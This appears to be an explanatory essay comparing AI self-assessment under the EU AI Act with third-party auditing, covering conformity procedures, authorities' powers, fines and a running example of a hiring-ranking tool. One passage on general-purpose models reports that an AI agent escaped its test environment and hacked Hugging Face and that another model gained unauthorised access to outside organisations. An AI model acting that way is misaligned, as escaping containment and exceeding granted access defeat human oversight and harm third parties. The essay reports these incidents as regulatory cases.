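# AI self-assessment backed by public authorities, compared with third-party auditing

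## Who can check an AI system: the provider, an auditor or the state

Rules for artificial intelligence often require a company to show that its system is safe, accurate or free of unlawful bias. Under self-assessment, the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, judges whether the system meets the requirements and documents that judgement. A public authority may investigate and punish afterwards. Under third-party auditing, a body that is neither the provider nor its customer examines the system or the company against stated criteria. The state can also do the examining itself. The European Union's AI Act has providers assess most of the systems it classes as high-risk, while New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Regulators of toys, radio transmitters and company accounts faced the same choice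 before AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### What the provider knows and what it stands to gain

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with data on past hires. The software company is the provider, and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer. The provider has nearly all the information about the tool's quality, including what the training data contained, how people over forty scored in the company's own tests and which complaints customers have sent in. The employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but never how the people it rejected would have performed. Rejected applicants may not know that software was involved. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites experts who give this as one reason so few applicants have sued, although more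 than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring, according to surveys.

The provider also gains most from a favourable verdict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, discuss this problem for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A company "grading their own homework", in their phrase, lacks credibility, while outsiders who may be more credible seldom get the access that the company has. They distinguish two ways a company's own assessment can go wrong. Its staff may miss a risk because they lack the expertise or because a close-knit team talks itself out of its doubts. Or they may see the risk but come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early to keep the release date. Fines give a company a reason to stop hiding what it knows, but they do less about risks that nobody in the company has the skill to find.

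Several of these writers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in the remedy they propose. A US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reached a similar view after a public consultation, but gave the companies more credit. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) acknowledges that internal assessors have better access to relevant material and that their methods were then more mature than those of outside evaluators. It still judges self-assessment "unlikely to be sufficient", because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

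When buyers cannot check quality, good providers suffer along with the public. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell sound cars from bad ones offer a middling price for all cars, so the owners of sound cars have little reason to sell. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. A provider that pays for careful testing cannot charge more for it if a careless rival can make the same claims. Openness alone does not solve this, they argue, since a company that publishes its tool's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors information to use against it, while a company that keeps quiet avoids that risk. Even professional investors struggle to assess AI companies. In a small survey they cite, of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought stronger responsible-AI practices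 made a company more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested the lemons problem with a simulated market. Participants made a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could hand each one to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Without any information about quality, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Participants who could see each system's accuracy score, but not a second score for the quality of its data, avoided poor systems at high rates. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, although it shrank when poor systems made up most of the pool. So even incomplete information helps buyers a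 good deal, but the experimenters supplied these scores and made sure they were true. In a real market, the provider decides what to publish unless someone else can inspect the system.

### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the subject, gives these definitions:

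- A first-party assessment is one by the organisation that provides the object, or that is itself the object. The software company testing its own ranking tool is the plain case. A consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control also counts as first-party.
- A second-party assessment is one by somebody with a user's interest in the object, such as an employer that tries the tool on last year's applications before it signs a contract.
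- A third-party assessment is one by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either, such as a testing laboratory.

Writers on AI use "second-party" and "third-party" differently from ISO. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of people who audit AI, calls an auditor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it examines and "third-party" if it does not. An auditor that the software company chooses and pays, but does not control, is therefore a second party under this definition but a third party under ISO's. ISO also treats regulators as second parties, because it lists them among the organisations that represent users, whereas *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a US Food and Drug Administration examination of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit.

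Here "third-party audit" means any examination by a body that is neither provider nor customer, except the state, whose examinations are treated as a separate option. This broad definition leaves open whether an auditor that depends on the provider's fees is actually independent. Raji and colleagues sensibly ask about the arrangement instead of the label: who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and who decides on publication. They point to the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, in which the client controlled the public's access to the auditor's findings.

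### Before release and after it

A check before release can stop a faulty tool for ranking applicants before it rejects anyone. The examiner runs test applications through the tool and compares the scores of similar candidates who differ in age or sex. In EU law, a conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. The provider or an outside body may carry it out.

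An examiner who checks a system after release can take real rankings from several employers and see who reached the interview. By then, the provider may have updated the model, and employers may be using it for jobs that nobody considered during testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes like these can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Older product rules offer a model for repeated checks. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how private bodies certify radio transmitters for the US communications regulator. These bodies must then keep testing samples, some of which may come from the marketplace, and report to the regulator every year. AI has little repeated checking of this kind so far. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, most checks on AI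 happen before release, whereas airlines and drug makers have long had to report what goes wrong in use.

Who checks an AI system and when they check it are separate choices, and a law can combine them. Under self-assessment backed by a public authority, the provider usually checks the system before sale and the state checks it afterwards.

### The product, the management system and the claim

An auditor may also examine the product, the company's management system or a claim the company has made, and the word "audited" doesn't specify which. A product audit examines how the ranking tool behaves, including whether its scores predict good work and whether a gap in employment, which may reflect an illness, lowers a candidate's score. A management system audit examines how the company runs itself, including whether someone is responsible for the risk of bias, and whether staff test each new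 version and can delay a release. An audit of a claim looks for evidence that a public statement by the company is true, for instance that the tool "does not disadvantage older applicants".

A favourable result on a company's management, its product or its claims is weak evidence about the others. A well-run company can sell a biased tool, and a true claim may cover only a small part of what matters. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element, and so cannot establish that the pot is safe. Raji and colleagues note that critics made a similar complaint about HireVue, accusing the company of drawing attention to narrow measures of fairness and away from the harder question of whether its product measured anything relevant to the job.

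Workday, an American company whose recruitment software many large employers use, announced in a press release that two outside assessors had approved its AI governance programme (Workday, 2025). One certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the other attested that it followed NIST's framework for AI risk. Both assessed the programme rather than how Workday's tools treat applicants, so their approval cannot show an employer whether the tools rank applicants fairly. The tools' treatment of applicants is at issue in a lawsuit that applicants brought in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Claims Journal reports that a federal judge let most of the recently added claims go ahead in June 2026. Workday calls the allegations false and says that it rigorously tests its products, which is a first-party claim. Mills (2026) reports in *AI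 Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the company moved in November 2026 to break up the group of some 15,000 people pursuing age claims, with a hearing set for March 2027. The allegations remain unproven.

### From voluntary promises to state approval

The possible arrangements run from almost no public involvement to a great deal of it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who judges the system | What the state does |
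|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | The company or its industry | The company | Applies only the general law |
| Enforced self-regulation | The state, often leaving detail to companies | The provider | Inspects and punishes failures |
| Mandatory third-party audit | The state or a body it recognises | An outside auditor | Requires the audit and may supervise auditors |
| State approval | The state | A public agency | Decides whether the product may go on sale |

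Real schemes combine these approaches. US law on children's products, for example, requires independent testing before sale and also provides for fines, market inspections and recalls.

The term "self-regulation" is confusing here because it has two meanings. It can mean that an industry writes its own rules, as when a group of AI companies agrees on a code of conduct, or that each company judges whether it complies with public rules. One can occur without the other. For Workday's ISO certificate, an outsider judged the company against a standard that no legislature wrote and no law required it to follow. A provider that assesses itself under the AI Act judges its own compliance, but with duties set by the legislature. Objections to letting companies choose their own duties therefore don't apply to the second kind, which is the main subject from here on. Whether that kind works depends on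 whether companies judge themselves honestly and competently, and on what happens to those that do not.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the test of success

Arguments for auditing often appeal to public trust, which is low. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of Americans, and 55% of the AI experts questioned, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. They propose independent certification as the cure, but nobody has yet tried it in the form they describe. More usefully, they distinguish responsible process, which concerns the steps a company takes, from trustworthiness, which concerns how the system performs for the people it affects. Trust differs from both because it is a belief held by buyers and the public.

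A certificate can raise trust in an AI system without making the system more trustworthy. For example, an employer may stop checking its ranking tool because an outside body has approved the vendor, while the tool continues to mark down candidates with gaps in their employment. This is false assurance, a favourable assessment of a system or company that does not meet the criteria, and it can leave applicants worse off than no assessment at all. Too little trust can also do harm. When Erlei and colleagues gave participants full information about a pool with many poor systems, participants avoided the poor ones but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. Their results were about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything. Higher public confidence is therefore an improvement only where the systems are trustworthy, and opinion polls cannot show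 whether they are.

A better test is whether an arrangement finds serious faults, gets them corrected, and lets outsiders tell good systems from bad ones, at a cost that companies and the public can bear. Checking that the ranking tool's paperwork is in order is not enough to find its faults if nobody runs applications through the software. Even an excellent audit fails if the company files the report and changes nothing. If every tool on the market holds the same certificate, the certificate doesn't help an employer choose between them.

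The test should include cost because checking can be excessive. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, advise US agencies to look for a "confidence point", where the risk and consequences of a faulty product balance the time and money needed to prove conformity. They stress that this point can only be estimated, not calculated. Their primer adds a rule of thumb that a supplier's own declaration is generally enough where a failure would do little harm, where penalties are suitable, or where bad products can be removed from the market. A ranking tool fits the first condition poorly, since a biased one can deprive thousands of people of jobs that a later recall will not restore. Self-assessment of such a tool therefore has to rely on the penalties and on the authority's power to withdraw it.

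The parts of the test can also conflict. Publishing every internal assessment would help employers compare ranking tools, but software companies told NTIA that mandatory publication would lead firms to examine themselves less thoroughly and so find fewer faults. The companies have an interest in avoiding publication, but their argument is plausible, because engineers who expect their memos to be used in court will hesitate to write them.

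## How the EU relies on self-assessment and what national authorities can do

The European Union's AI Act is the most complete law so far that combines self-assessment with oversight by public authorities. Before the first sale of most high-risk systems, the provider decides whether the main requirements apply, checks that its system meets them and signs a declaration that it does. Market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the EU market, can then demand the provider's files, order it to correct or withdraw the system, and fine it. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how well providers assess themselves under these rules. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, and the European Commission has begun to enforce them.

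### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rule applies where EU law already requires an outside check of a product, such as many medical devices, and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it. The rule on uses refers to Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, education, essential services and policing. The recruitment entry covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications". EU AI Act Docs, a supplier of compliance templates, considers those words broad enough to cover software that only sorts and routes application documents. The tool for ranking job applicants is clearly covered by the recruitment entry.

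A provider may still conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets out the test. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and its intended purpose must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
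- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment that somebody else will make.

This exception never covers a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will work. The ranking tool does this, so its provider cannot use the exception. A program that only converts CVs into a common format probably could, because that is a narrow procedural task. Software that moves "relevant experience" to the top of each CV is harder to classify. Its provider might call this preparation, while a regulator might answer that it affects who gets an interview.

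Nobody outside the company has to agree with its conclusion before it sells the system. The provider must write down its reasoning, show it to an authority on request and, under the European Commission's *Article 49*, register the system in an EU database. The original Act also required the entry to include a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where it sold the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed both items. According to *Annex VIII* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial online edition of the Act, the entry still includes the system's name, purpose and market status, and the condition that the provider relies on.

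An official can therefore see in the database that a provider has claimed the exception for preparatory tasks, but must request the provider's file to learn why. EU legislators said the change would make registration simpler and more proportionate. It seems to save providers little work, since they must still write out their full reasoning, and the public loses the only part of it they would have seen.

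### The provider's own checks

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, give deployers clear instructions, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. For the ranking tool, this includes looking for biases in the hiring data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider then carries out the conformity assessment itself, under a procedure that EU law calls internal control. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out three checks for the provider:

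1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its internal rules and responsibilities for building and testing AI, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The procedure mostly concerns documents, and Annex VI does not require a new test of the ranking tool at this stage. Testing is part of the earlier work on risk. If the company's engineers tested the tool on very few older applicants, the assessment will have the same gap unless a colleague notices it. Under Annex VI, that colleague can be one of the people who built the tool.

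The technical documentation describes the system's purpose, design, data, tests and limits. It must be clear and complete enough for an authority to assess compliance, although smaller companies may use a simplified form. An incomplete file weakens the provider's assessment and makes it harder for an inspector to establish later what the provider tested before the sale and what it found.

If the provider is satisfied that its system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for that claim, and applies the CE mark, also used on toys and kettles. The mark is followed by a number only if a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, took part in the procedure. An employer who doesn't know this may assume that the CE mark on a self-assessed ranking tool means an outsider has approved it.

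The database entry for a high-risk system contains more than the entry for a system under the exception. It includes a short description of the system's inputs and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use, but not the technical documentation. An employer choosing between two ranking tools can therefore compare the providers' claims, but not the tests behind them.

After the sale, the provider must follow its monitoring plan and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for these plans. Instead, the Commission is to issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. With or without a template, providers will find it difficult to monitor a ranking tool, because employers hold the data on who was interviewed and hired.

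A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, however, changes that the provider planned and described in its original documentation do not count as substantial. A ranking tool that keeps learning from each employer's new hires could change a good deal within those limits without a second assessment.

### When an outside body must do the assessment

Notified bodies have a narrow role. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 changes together divide the work as follows.

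| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, essential services and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body that the provider chooses |
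| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if they need an outside assessment | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever must assess the product under existing product law |

Biometric systems here include those that identify people at a distance, categorize them by physical traits or infer their emotions. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace with few exceptions, so software that reads applicants' emotions from video interviews would have to fall within an exception before the company selling it needed to find a notified body.

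An assessment by a notified body goes further than internal control. Under Annex VII, the body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can obtain the training and test data. It can require more tests or run its own if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If it approves the system, it issues a certificate and then periodically audits the provider's quality management.

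A harmonised standard can remove the need for an outside assessment of a biometric system. The standard turns a general legal requirement into detailed technical steps, and EU law presumes that a provider who follows them meets the requirement. The reasoning seems to be that a detailed standard leaves the provider less room for lenient judgement, so an outside assessor matters less. The Act does not apply this reasoning to recruitment, where the provider of a tool that ranks applicants does its own assessment whether or not a standard exists. Without a standard, the provider alone decides, at first, what it means for data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people who apply for jobs.

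So far, providers have almost no standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work but not how the AI system must perform. The rest were still in development. Unless more standards or the Commission's substitute are ready by December 2027, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body.

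The law for a regulated product also governs how the AI inside it is assessed. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The Omnibus confirmed that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. It also made outside checks somewhat stricter by requiring assessments under product law to include the provider's quality management for AI. This arrangement no longer covers machinery, and the Commission is to add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

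The Act limits outside assessment partly because certifiers had little experience of AI when it was drafted. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment and the other uses that providers now assess alone. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The EU could therefore move ranking tools to third-party assessment without rewriting the Act, although Parliament or the member states could object. Evidence on how internal control has worked will take time to gather, because providers do not have to use it before December 2027.

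### What an authority can demand and order

A 55-year-old applicant may suspect that the ranking tool marked her down for her age. Once the high-risk duties apply, employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a system, which removes one obstacle to complaints. Anyone may then complain to the market surveillance authority.

The authority can begin with the provider's records. The European Commission's *Article 74* entitles it to full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, where it needs them for its work. Officials can do this remotely. They may also use the powers of ordinary product inspectors, who can make unannounced visits and buy samples under a cover identity. An official could test the complaint directly by posing as an employer, buying the ranking tool and running it on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age.

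Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or have found them insufficient. This restriction may matter little for the ranking tool, since test applications are likely to reveal age bias sooner than reading the code would.

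Bodies that enforce equality law can see the records too. Under the Omnibus, they request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if it does not already have them. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination took place, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. Equality bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to question the company directly.

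If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the tool against all the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 79* describes what follows if the tool fails:

1. The authority orders the company to correct the tool, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, or less if the authority or another product law sets a shorter limit.
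2. If the company does not take adequate action, the authority itself restricts or bans the tool in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate steps as well.

Fifteen working days is a short time to retrain and retest a model, so a provider may have to take a seriously biased tool off the market before fixing it.

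The authority can also overrule a provider that has declared its system not to be high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, it evaluates the classification and, if it disagrees, orders the company to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The article provides for fines if the company fails to do so in time, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A company that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time does not face these fines. This is fair to companies facing vague criteria, but it also gives them some reason to classify doubtful systems as not high-risk.

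Member states set the detailed rules on penalties within the limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The table applies both rules to two imaginary companies.

| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | Ceiling for a small company with €20 million turnover | Ceiling for a large company with €2 billion turnover |
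|---|---|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 million | €140 million |
| Breaking the duties of providers, deployers and others | €15 million or 3% | €600,000 | €60 million |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €200,000 | €20 million |

Since the Omnibus, the lower ceiling on fines has also applied to companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized, except when the fine is for a banned practice. When setting a fine, an authority must consider factors such as how many people the breach affected, whether the company acted deliberately and whether it reported the problem itself.

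The third row matters for self-assessment because authorities rely heavily on what providers tell them. A large company could face a fine of up to €60 million for selling a biased tool, but only up to €20 million for misleading the officials who ask about it. Whether these fines deter companies also depends on how often authorities inspect, and Articles 74 to 80 set no minimum number of inspections.

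### Later deadlines and missing institutions

Authorities have formally had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment, from that date to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An authority can already act against banned practices, but it cannot yet penalise a company for a careless assessment of a ranking tool.

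Many existing tools will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling that system afterwards without assessing it, as long as the design does not change significantly. A ranking tool already on the market could in theory remain exempt well into the 2030s, but software companies change their products often, so much will depend on what authorities count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

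EU legislators gave two main reasons for the postponement: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for outside assessment. They gave no figures for how many member states had working authorities or how many notified bodies could assess AI, so the size of the shortage is not clear from the regulation. Progress differs between countries. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guide to conformity assessment that covers the declaration, the CE mark and notified bodies.

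The legislators also made a temporary arrangement for outside assessments. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices or other regulated products may assess the AI in them if they have passed checks of their independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The arrangement should keep assessments from stopping completely when the product rules begin, although experience with medical devices does not guarantee that a body can assess a machine-learning model.

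### The AI Office's share of the work

National authorities will not supervise every system. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside them. That responsibility also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a frontier developer sold a ranking tool that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer. If a small software company built the same tool on a model licensed from that developer, the small company's national authority would supervise it instead.

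The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, and some others. It can order a company to explain its system, appoint outside experts and auditors, and accept binding commitments from the company instead of finding against it. A company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office can also recover the costs of its investigation from a company that broke the rules. It has five years to act. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports on draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

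The AI Office also became responsible for pre-sale assessments of the systems it supervises that need a third-party assessment. These are few, and most are biometric systems. The Commission must pass the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and bill the provider. Providers can ordinarily choose any notified body, but here the Commission chooses, so a notified body gains less by being lenient with the company that pays it.

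### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models assess themselves under a separate part of the Act, with no notified body, declaration of conformity or CE mark. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. In practice, these duties fall on the frontier developers.

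The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025. A developer can sign the Code or show another way that it meets its duties. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories are expected to test their models themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. Outside testing is not expected if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searches for a suitable evaluator and finds none. The developer chooses the evaluator and decides whether to release the model, so this remains self-assessment with some outside evidence. According to the European Parliament's timeline, following the Code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for these models.

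Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August and more demanding since. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it information that a company's own assessment leaves out.

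The Commission took a harder tone after two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

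Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have announced a fine or a finding against any model developer.

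The inquiry shows that the AI Office will not simply accept what a developer chooses to send. But it began after outsiders had already suffered breaches, so it does not show that the AI Office can spot a poor risk assessment in advance. The inquiry's legal basis is also in dispute. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption excludes testing from the Act. If they are right, the AI Office could demand a risk assessment for a model on the market, but not for an unreleased one that breaks out of a developer's test environment.

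## The case for self-assessment with an enforcer behind it

Defenders of the EU's arrangement say that the provider should check its own system because it knows the system best, can test every new version and is the one who can fix any faults. Penalties, they argue, give it a reason to check honestly. This argument depends heavily on the enforcer. Companies in three older industries have checked themselves or each other, with good results in American nuclear power, poor ones in chemicals and disastrous ones in aviation, at Boeing. The difference seems to depend largely on whether a regulator could judge the companies' work, and the EU's AI authorities have not yet shown that they can judge providers' work.

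### Why the provider should check first

The software company already has nearly all the information about its tool for ranking job applicants. An outside auditor would need weeks to catch up, and would learn much of it from the company's engineers. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that a company can usually work out how to prevent a harm more cheaply than the government can. They add that managers are more likely to accept rules that their own company wrote. But they note that companies have no motive of their own to spend money on the public's behalf or to reveal what they know.

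Self-assessment can also be faster. If the software company updates its tool every week, an annual audit examines one version in 52, while the company can test every version itself and stop a faulty one the same afternoon. An auditor with permanent access could run automatic tests as well, so this argument supports frequent checks more than self-assessment in particular.

Defenders also want responsibility to stay with whoever can correct the fault. When an auditor has approved a biased tool, the company can say it relied on an expert, and the auditor can say the company withheld the relevant data. A provider that assesses itself has no auditor to blame. But the law can also keep responsibility with the provider when a third party does the assessment. In the EU, a provider that uses a notified body still signs the declaration of conformity and remains responsible for the product.

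Auditors were also scarce when the EU chose its approach. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, argued that internal checks with strong enforcement afterwards could be "an effective and reasonable solution". It noted that regulation was at an early stage, the industry was very innovative and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". It also sought to avoid overburdening notified bodies, which would need time to build up capacity.

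Cost was a weaker reason for self-assessment, at least on the Commission's own figures. The Commission expected an average high-risk system to cost about €170,000, and compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000. Verification might add another €3,000 to €7,500, less than 5% of the system's price. The shortage of competent auditors was harder to solve, because even with enough money it takes time to train people to examine machine-learning models.

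More than half of those who gave the Commission a view on enforcement favoured self-assessment with enforcement afterwards. Support was strongest among business associations, whose members would be assessing themselves, so the consultation is better evidence of companies' preferences than of whether this approach works.

### Regulating how a company plans

Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three ways to write a safety rule. A technology-based rule prescribes a method, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on smoke, and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule requires the company to find its own hazards, plan how to control them and check that the controls work.

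American meat and poultry plants have worked under a management-based rule since the late 1990s. Each plant must identify the points in its process where it can prevent contamination, set a limit for each one, monitor it and record the results. Government inspectors don't have to approve the plant's plan in advance, but they can read it, inspect the records and take their own samples. The AI Act's duties on risk management, documentation and monitoring follow much the same pattern.

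According to Coglianese and Lazer, management-based regulation is most useful when companies differ widely and the government cannot easily measure the results. A single prescribed method would suit few of the companies, and a limit is of little use if nobody can tell when a company exceeds it. AI providers differ widely, but whether officials can measure the results depends on the system. Paired test CVs can reveal age bias in a ranking tool, so a performance rule might work just as well there. The worst harms from a frontier model may be rare or may never have happened, which makes a management-based rule more attractive but also makes it harder for officials to tell a good plan from a bad one.

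Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to explain why these rules need penalties. A company first decides whether to look for problems, and then whether to act on what it finds. Acting brings the company a net gain or loss, *M*. If *M* is positive, the government only has to make the company look, because the company will then act out of self-interest. If *M* is negative, the company acts only when it expects the penalty for inaction to cost more than the remedy. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

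Suppose correcting age bias would cost the software company €150,000 more than it would gain, and the fine for leaving the bias in place would be €600,000. A company that cares only about money will correct the tool if it thinks the chance of being fined is above 25%. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty is only €60,000, so the company will leave the tool as it is.

Under this model, a company that suspects an expensive fault may prefer not to look for it, since looking costs money and may force it to choose between a costly remedy and a penalty. Authorities therefore have to punish careless searches as well as faults that a company found and ignored, even though careless searches are harder to prove.

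### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe how a regulator can get honest behaviour from companies without prosecuting all of them. It starts by cooperating, becomes tougher if the company resists and relents when the company complies. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid, in which the wide base represents the large share of cases that should end there. Their example has six levels:

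1. **Persuasion.** An official explains the problem and asks the company to correct it.
2. **A warning letter.** The company now knows that the regulator has a record of the problem and may punish it next.
3. **A civil fine.** Delay starts to cost the company money.
4. **Criminal prosecution.** The company risks a conviction and public disgrace.
5. **Suspension of its licence or closure of the plant.** The company loses income until it complies.
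6. **Permanent loss of its licence.** The company can no longer do this business.

The threat of severe penalties has to be credible because it affects how companies respond to early warnings. If small fines are the worst that can happen, a rich company can ignore a warning letter and treat the fines as a running cost. It may also gain by stalling, since delay postpones the expense of complying and may win concessions, unless penalties rise with every refusal.

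But a severe sanction is of little use by itself. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Viewers and politicians would accept this only after an extraordinary offence, so the station can safely ignore the threat for lesser offences. The regulator also needs milder sanctions that it would actually use.

Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence for the pyramid is suggestive at best. An earlier study, on which Braithwaite worked, sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. It identified a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Companies may have complied without being punished because the threat was so credible, or the regulators may have been too timid to act. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how well these agencies achieved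 their aims.

A second proposed pyramid covers whole industries. A government first lets an industry regulate itself, then moves to enforced self-regulation and finally to detailed state rules with increasingly automatic punishment. The prospect of stricter rules gives trade associations a reason to discipline careless members.

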